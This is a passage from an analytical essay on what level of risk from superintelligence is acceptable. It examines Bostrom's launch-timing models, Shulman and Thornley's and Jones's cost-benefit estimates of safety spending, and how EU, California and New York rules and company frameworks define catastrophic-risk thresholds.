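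The difference arises because Bostrom counts only the lives of people alive today. For the sake of analysis, he takes a person-affecting view, so later generations add nothing to the gain or the loss. Extinction would then cut short the lives of eight billion people, nearly all of whom will die within a century anyway unless medicine advances greatly. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

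### The 97% cutoff

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence at once or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left (a life expectancy of 73, minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. That gives an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

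(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

This is the break-even formula again, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. The number of people cancels out, because each of them faces the same gamble.

The cutoff is much lower if superintelligence adds only 20 years, for a total of 60:

x < 1 − 40/60 = 1/3

If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, they count as 120 and the cutoff is two thirds. If they are ten times as good, the cutoff is 93%.

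Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But in the comments on his online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. In November, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) put the figure in a headline and described it as theoretical.

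### From whether to when

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Waiting lowers the risk of the launch, but some people die in the meantime.

If the risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, another year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points. During that year, about 2.5% of people die. Half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the wait costs the equivalent of about 1.25 points and is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 10%, the next year of work removes only one point and the deaths cost about 2.25, so waiting no longer pays. The best time to launch lies between the two, when the risk reaches

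(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. For a cut of 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch comes at a risk of 19%. The delays in this table are Bostrom's, and the launch risks follow from his formula:

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
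|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, a misprint that a reader caught by rerunning the model.)

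Very slow safety progress favors an early launch because waiting achieves little while people keep dying. Very fast progress also favors an early launch, since the safety work is soon done. The longest waits come when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

The model's rule is to launch once the risk falls to a set level, and steady safety work eventually lowers it that far. This answers one commenter's worry that each year's population would ask for the same delay again, so that the launch would never come.

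The second column matters most for a regulator. The tolerable risk falls from 97% to 0.5% only because another year of waiting would achieve more, while the value people place on their lives stays the same. Anyone using this model to set a threshold would need to estimate how fast safety research will progress, which is about as hard as estimating the risk itself.

### Discounting and better lives

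A discount rate shrinks the centuries that superintelligence might add. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as about 33 present years, and the 40 years that people have now count as 18. The cutoff for a choice between now and never then falls from 97% to 44%. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from nothing to 29 years. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, it is 142 years, when everyone now alive would be dead. (The model still has about 3% of them living, because it gives people the same 2.5% risk of death at every age.)

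Discounting can also favor speed. If life after the launch is much better, impatient people want it sooner. The next table starts from a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year:

| Discount rate | Delay if later life is as good as now | Delay if it is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

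All these figures are Bostrom's except the 9.2 years, which follows from his formula. The reversal depends on more than the quality of later life. If the starting risk is 80% and falls by 1% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the delay from 22 years to 31, even if later life is twice as good.

Making later life even better has a limited effect. At a 3% discount rate, life that is ten times as good cuts the delay in the second table to 4.1 years. Even if it were infinitely good, the formula would give a delay of 3.6 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

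So far, the 1,000th year of life has counted as much as the 50th, apart from discounting. Bostrom also considers the case where each added year counts for less, using a curvature of 0.26 from research in health economics. This is like the curvature in Jones's model, but applied to years of life instead of consumption. Doubling a person's remaining years then makes them only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the person would refuse a coin flip between double the time and instant death. With a 3% discount rate and later life twice as good, adding this curvature lengthens the delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 25% to 21%.

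The effect is small partly because 0.26 is a low curvature. With a curvature of 1 or more, the same formula would make instant death infinitely bad and rule out an immediate launch, however small the risk. The curvature estimates come from people thinking about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for lifespans of 1,400 years.

### The old, the sick and the poor

A single launch date can't suit everyone. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch, and less time to wait for a safer one. Under his basic formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left would do best to wait about four months and launch at a risk of 48%. For someone with 60 years left, the best wait is nearly 13 years, when the risk would be 13%.

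Many ethicists give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom argues, without estimating by how much, that this shortens the best delay. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait, even though their populations are younger.

This depends on who counts as worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but years beyond that add little. The old have already had their share and the young have the most to lose, so the best delay is much longer. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but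 it doesn't show that a 90-year-old's claim to more years is as strong as a child's.

### A short pause near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. The risk falls by 5% a year until the system is built, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows again. With a 3% discount rate and the middle curvature, the best plan is to finish the system and then pause for 1.3 years before releasing it.

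If developers could also speed up the work, their best strategy in the model would be to skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By my calculation from his rates, developers would then launch at a risk of 26% instead of 20%.

Using test results to decide when to launch an AI system can work better than setting the date in advance. In Bostrom's model, riskier systems fail tests more often, and the decision-maker launches sooner after passes and later after failures. Compared with a fixed date, this lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another.

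Real pauses could go wrong in ways the formulas leave out. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programs, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom prefers that a leading company use its own head start to work on safety, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He accepts that allowing release only after a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but doubts that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough.

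### What the 97% does not show

When a reader took the 97% as an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this description could be "highly misleading". The figure shows only that life expectancy rises under the stated assumptions. It does not account for how the gains are distributed, for example, and it counts every year of life as equally valuable. He also writes that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

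Bostrom leaves the impersonal standpoint, which would count future generations, for later work that he says may never get done. He treats the person-affecting view as one of the views in a "moral parliament", without arguing that it is correct, and thinks it useful to work out what each view implies separately.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He expects readers to take away the case for speed, while Bostrom can always answer that he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström holds researchers responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if superintelligence may arrive before they publish the rest of the analysis.

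The paper's wording partly supports this criticism. The table with the 97% figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract compares superintelligence to surgery before it mentions whose interests count. But the next sentence of the abstract states the person-affecting standpoint plainly, and the conclusion opens by repeating it. Marginal Revolution's February 2026 blog post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, also quoted that sentence. Philosophers often examine one view at a time, as Bostrom's earlier papers did with the impersonal standpoint.

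### What living people want

A more serious objection is that the model leaves out much of what living people care about. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit mentioned people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. A person-affecting view could include such wishes, since the people who have them exist.

Bostrom thinks love for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would accept a faster launch for their grandparents' sake. But this doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue. In reply to Kulveit, he left that wish to the impersonal analysis, which his paper omits, although it's a preference of people alive today.

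Commenters disagreed about how strong the wish is. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the plainest way did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another, habryka, suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He was confident that they would call it a catastrophe, even though it would be no loss in a calculation that counts only the welfare of existing people. He also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, probably sacrificing everyone born since.

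Even a moderate concern for the future lengthens the best delay considerably. A reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

The choice between now and never is less sensitive to how much people value humanity's survival. If everyone valued it as much as 40 more years of their own life, the cutoff would fall from 33% to 20% when superintelligence adds 20 years to their lives, but only from 97% to 94% when it lets them live for 1,400 years. For the cutoff to fall to 10% in the 1,400-year case, they would have to value humanity's survival as much as about 12,000 years of their own life.

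### Consent and unequal gains

Häggström predicts that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. The Australian survey discussed earlier partly supports him, since half of the respondents refused a 1% risk even for 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change. Under the simple model, a 33% risk would be acceptable for the 20 years alone.

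He therefore wants informed consent. Requiring it from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population. Kulveit made a similar point, and Bostrom replied that a patient decides whether to have surgery but may still want someone to analyze the options. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may act on it. Unlike a patient, a majority that voted for the launch would also risk the lives of everyone who refused.

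The average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. Suppose only one person in ten could get the treatment. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the cutoff 77%, but the other nine would risk their lives for no extra years. A commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would benefit. The average gain would then be less than five hours per person, and the cutoff about 1 in 80,000. Bostrom acknowledges that some people or countries might benefit more than others, but treats this as outside the paper's scope.

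According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, under the simple model, a launch would also be acceptable if it were certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. A critic found this horrifying, and added that anyone who cares about humanity's future should think a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations outside the model.

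### Other routes to a longer life

The models assume that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. A 20-year delay in getting treatments to people would lower the cutoff in the simple model only to about 95%. Doubt about whether the treatments would ever work matters more. With a 10% chance of 1,400 years of life and otherwise no gain, the cutoff is 77%, and with a 1% chance it is 25%. Anyone who finds it strange to accept a 25% risk of killing everyone for a 1% chance of very long lives has a reason to distrust simple averages of life expectancy.

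The models also include no outcome worse than death. Several commenters feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant living 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the cutoff for that failure would be 49%.

Longer lives might also come without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine were certain to give people now alive the same 1,400 years, the cutoff would be zero unless superintelligence also made life better. The cutoff would be 49% if such a breakthrough had a 50% chance of happening, and 87% if it had a 10% chance. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence.

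Bostrom also tests a case with a starting risk of 50% in which death rates fall to the lower level just as the system becomes available. The best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 at 1.5%. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. One commenter considered this a glaring omission in a paper so thorough about other uncertainties.

Another commenter proposed cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, because it endangers nobody else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. But he noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, that longevity research has been slow, and that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in the meantime. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence will speed up longevity research, which he sees as another reason to start any pause as late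 as possible.

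## Cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive today

Bostrom counts only living people and often finds a large risk of extinction worth taking. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (*Essays on Longtermism*, 2025), also rest their case on the interests of the living, but conclude that governments should do far more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They use the same cost-benefit methods that American agencies apply to transport and pollution rules.

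### A 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their risk estimates mainly from Toby Ord, who put the chance over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

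That is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe before then would kill at least five in nine of them. An American's chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years is therefore at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. Allowing for the chance of dying of something else first lowers this to about 1%, roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

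These inputs are open to dispute. Some researchers doubt that a nuclear war would darken the sky enough to starve billions. Ord's 10% for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which could leave most people alive but without control over their future, whereas Shulman and Thornley treat it all as mass death. On the other hand, spreading the 10% evenly over the century gives only about 1% for this decade, which is too low if human-level AI arrives soon. These disputes don't change the cost-benefit test, which depends on how much the spending reduces risk, not on the initial level of risk.

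### What the measures cost and save

Shulman and Thornley propose measures that would cost about $320 billion over ten years, and they allow for up to $400 billion. About $176 billion would pay for the Biden administration's 2023 biodefense plans, extended to a decade. Another $122 billion would go to building and running a network that checks American waterways and wastewater for genetic traces of new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get $10 billion, about 3% of the total.

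They assume that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. This figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, and they support it with a thought experiment. If we imagine a great many worlds that fit what we know about ours, they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

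Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value of a statistical life for 2021 was $7 million, so the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount it at 7% a year, as if all the costs came now and all the benefits in ten years:

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

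The package passes a cost-benefit test. It would still pass, with a benefit of $517 billion, if the test counted only Americans alive today, because they would gain about 80% of the life-years saved.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk removed. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

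On the cautious figures, the US government should pay up to $646 million for each one-in-a-million cut in the risk of global catastrophe. The $10 billion for AI would have to lower the risk by about 15 in a million to justify its cost. But a package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if parts of it fail. If the AI work alone removed 0.05 percentage points of risk, the other $310 billion would buy only the remaining 0.05 points, worth $323 billion, and some of that spending would probably cost more than its benefits are worth.

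Smaller and poorer countries would also find it harder to justify the whole package. For a country with a fifth of America's population that values a life at half as much, the benefit is only $65 billion. Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the costs. On the cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but it could be worthwhile for a group of countries.

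The case for pandemic measures can also draw on experience. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the proposed measures would cost. There has been no AI disaster whose cost could be estimated in this way, so the case for reducing AI risk depends entirely on forecasts.

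### Overshoot

Longtermists could reach the same conclusion by counting the future lives that extinction would prevent. Shulman and Thornley object that many people reject the premise, and that the argument "overshoots" because it supports not only the measures they recommend but also sacrifices that voters would never accept.

If the analysis also counted future people, using Bostrom's lower estimate of 10^16 future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives would be worth $70 trillion, more than twice America's yearly output.

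Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it took such calculations seriously. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even a very small risk. It could build underground colonies, permanently cut off from the rest of the world, where residents train to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and the arts. Very cautious regulation might also deprive people of cures for diseases. They argue that no democratic government could keep such a policy going, and they see moral objections to one that tried.

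A longtermist could reply that valuing future people fully doesn't entitle the state to demand unlimited sacrifices from present ones. This avoids excessive demands, but it doesn't specify how much sacrifice is too much. Cost-benefit analysis sets the limit at roughly what people would pay for their own safety.

Shulman and Thornley claim that little would be lost by counting only people alive today. The measures that best protect the far future also tend to save living people cheaply, and each extra measure achieves less than the last. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of ending civilization if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of spread lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If better detection has already halved the chance that a spreading pathogen ends civilization, the same research lowers the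 total risk by only 0.25 points.

They don't estimate the size of the remaining gap, though. Their claim is most convincing for laboratory safety and disease detection, and least convincing for delays as long as those in Bostrom's argument about settling space, which would leave living people much worse off.

### Refuges

Some projects would do little for people alive today but might matter greatly to future generations. The main example is a refuge, a large shelter in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild. It would save only a tiny share of the people alive today, so it would normally fail a cost-benefit test that counts only their safety.

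Shulman and Thornley would justify such projects by counting people's "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount they would pay to further their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice did something similar when it assessed rules on access to buildings, considering what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make access easier for those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges and similar projects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

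Longtermists would then have to persuade the public, and some evidence suggests they could. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction without prompting. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But people who agree that extinction is uniquely bad may still be unwilling to pay for a refuge.

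Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to commit not to push governments, even in private, beyond what citizens would pay. Otherwise voters may refuse to cooperate at all, for fear that longtermists in office would impose burdens on them.

### Jones's estimate of safety spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones, whose earlier model gave cutoffs for adopting AI, estimates how much spending is worthwhile. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's American GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is over 5% of GDP a year. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

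The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so Jones needs a model of how much risk money can remove. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP removes half of the removable part. After spending n years' worth of GDP, the risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^n

so the first year's worth lowers it from 1% to 0.75%. The model's best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

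This result conflicts with Jones's own value of life. The plan removes 0.33 points of risk, worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life, but 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. The formula values a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as if it were one. Counting all ten years changes most of the answers to zero:

| Case | Published share of GDP a year | Recalculated |
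|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| One later generation also counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |

In the published column, spending first rises and then falls as it becomes more effective, because money that achieves little is not worth spending and less money is needed when it achieves a lot. The last row adds a later generation the size of the present population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

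Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or money could do little to reduce it. If all ten years of sacrifice were counted, spending would be justified in only about one run in six.

The case for spending is stronger if the risk is higher. Under Jones's baseline assumption about how effective spending is, some spending is worthwhile in the corrected model once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median answer in one survey of AI researchers, the optimal amount is about 8% of GDP a year.

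The effectiveness of the spending matters just as much. Under Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower the combined risk from their three dangers by at least 0.1 percentage points, more than 20 times as much. Neither figure is supported by much evidence. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion a year "straightforward" to justify. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending that much for ten years would have to lower every American's risk of death by about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. It would easily do so under Shulman and Thornley's assumption, but not under Jones's baseline.

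Concern for descendants matters less when safety measures are cheap. If the measures are as effective as Shulman and Thornley assume, the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify paying for them. If they are as effective as Jones assumes and the risk is 1%, whether to spend anything depends on whether the analysis counts a later generation.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports his estimate with Americans' response to Covid-19. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the response reduced economic activity by about 4% of GDP. He argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

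At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 a person, while 4% of GDP is about $3,400 a person. The lost output would have been worth it if it prevented the deaths of at least an additional 0.034% of the population. But the comparison doesn't show how many deaths the lost output prevented, or how many deaths from AI the same money would prevent. Jones acknowledges that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

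In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, presented at a conference, the economist Danial Lashkari raised further doubts. He noted that Covid caused identifiable deaths and that the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what to spend money on. He suggested climate change as another comparison, and put the share the United States already spends on preventing it at 0.6% to 1.2%. Climate risks follow more predictable trends, so even that comparison may make AI forecasts seem more reliable than they are.

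He also asked whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, as Jones's models assume. He mentioned catastrophes without deaths, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power, which the value of a statistical life does not cover.

### A spending rule and a threshold

Most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast companies develop it, as Lashkari pointed out. Jones separates the two by assuming that AI will be developed and asking only how much to spend on safety. This gives a rule for deciding when a safety measure removes enough risk to be worth its cost, rather than a threshold for deciding when the danger is too great to go ahead at all.

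A rule for how much to spend on reducing a risk does not determine whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose one AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and no known measure would reduce it. A second has a 0.1% chance, and $1 billion would halve it. The spending rule recommends spending nothing on the first system and $1 billion on the second. A regulator who relied on this rule alone would let the more dangerous system proceed.

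British nuclear regulators used two kinds of rule. The ALARP duty governed how much operators had to spend on reducing risk, and a separate upper limit ruled out some risks however much the operator had spent. Shulman and Thornley's argument supports a spending rule for AI but doesn't provide an upper limit on risk.

Paying for research also leaves companies free to race. Gilson reports Jones's view that AI labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each expects the others to continue and thinks it may be safer than they are. Publicly funded safety research might help all of them but would give none of them a reason to stop.

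One can turn the same prices into a threshold by adding the benefits of going ahead. At $7 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $2,310 trillion. Suppose AI would raise American output by a tenth, or $3.1 trillion a year. Over the next 40 years, discounted at 3%, that is worth about $72 trillion, and the break-even risk is

72 / (72 + 2,310) ≈ 3%

If AI would also double everyone's remaining years, and the added years are as good as the first, the gain is at least as large as the loss, and the break-even risk rises to 50% or more. Under Bostrom's assumption of 1,400 years of life, it rises to 97%. All these calculations count the same people. Shulman and Thornley leave out AI's benefits because they are weighing the cost of safety measures, while Bostrom's simplest model leaves out the option of making AI safer first.

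### Who is left out

Counting only people alive today is a moral position, even when it is an agency's usual practice. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation is narrower, because it counts only Americans. Reducing the risk of an event that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives on average, and fewer than 4% of them are American. The $400 billion package costs about $2.2 million for each American life saved, but only $80,000 for each life saved anywhere. Shulman and Thornley see a case for counting foreigners too, and note that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions.

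When deciding whether to spend money on a measure, it is usually safe to leave some of the people it would benefit out of the analysis. If the benefits to living Americans alone justify the cost, counting foreigners and good future lives can only strengthen the case. People who hold the total view and people who hold a person-affecting view can therefore support the same measure for different reasons. Someone who expects the future to be bad on balance might still object to a measure that works by preventing extinction.

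Counting only people alive today can make a risk threshold too loose. Suppose a regulator accepts the 3% risk because living Americans would gain on average. If 10^16 future lives also count, and the gain in output still lasts only 40 years, the loss becomes about 30 million times larger while the gain stays the same. The break-even risk then falls to about one in a billion. A longtermist who supports Shulman and Thornley's package would therefore still reject the 3% limit.

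## AI laws and company frameworks: limits without an agreed probability

The calculations in the previous sections put the highest acceptable risk from AI anywhere between one in a billion and 97%. The European Union, California and New York have all regulated the most capable AI models without choosing a figure. They name the kinds of harm that developers must guard against, and leave each developer to decide how unlikely those harms have to be.

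### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most capable general-purpose models. A company can do this by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission's power to enforce the Act against these companies was due to begin on August 2, 2026, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

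Every company that signs the Code must examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. For each, it develops scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number, but the Code also accepts a label such as "moderate", or a combination such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. One company could call a 1% chance unlikely while another reserved the word for one in a million. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries very rarely express risk limits in words alone.

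The company then applies its own "risk acceptance criteria". For the four named dangers, these must include measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached. They may also include risk estimates. The company must leave a safety margin, since tests can understate a model's abilities and users can get around safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and reassess it before going ahead.

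The Code therefore requires companies to set limits on capability and explain why those limits keep the risk acceptable, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own tolerance but must fix the criteria in advance, so they can't relax them just before a release. This restrains a company tempted to loosen its criteria later, but not one whose criteria were loose from the start. Each company must also send the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification before putting a model on the market. Officials can question a weak justification, but the Code gives them no figure to compare it with.

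### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Brookings estimates that these duties cover five to eight companies.

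California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. An earlier draft, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set the threshold at 100 people. The federal transport department values a life at $14.2 million, which puts 50 deaths at $710 million, fairly close to the $1 billion limit for property damage.

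These figures determine which dangers a developer has to write about in its published safety framework, but they don't limit anything themselves. In the framework, the developer describes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies. The only guide to probability is the phrase "foreseeable and material", and the statute defines neither word.

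A developer must follow its own framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines give companies a reason to write vaguely. A company that promised to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 could be fined for breaking that promise, but it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to keep a risk "low".

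As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act concerned "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the New York bill also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that adopt California's definition, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks that the two states require as identical. For extinction, the change from a probable consequence to a material risk may matter more than the change from 100 people to 50. A developer could argue that a 1% chance of killing everyone is not a probable consequence, but would struggle to argue that it is immaterial.

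The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York adopted the law amid debate over whether federal law should override state AI rules. Both states already accept some federal standards in place of their own, but only for incident reporting, as Davis Polk explains for New York.

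| Rule | Harm that brings a danger within the rule | Guide to probability | Who sets the capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No minimum number of deaths | Risk must be "acceptable" | Developer |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Developer |

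### The companies' own frameworks

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three policies began with capability thresholds. According to Koessler and colleagues, for the first versions the companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was, although Anthropic planned to take likelihood into account. OpenAI called its levels "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do.

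Google came closer to a limit on risk in 2018, when it promised to go ahead with a potentially harmful application only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues count this as a very vague risk threshold. In terms of the break-even formula, Google was promising to stay well below p*. Anyone applying that promise to extinction would have to decide how large the loss is, including whether to count future generations.

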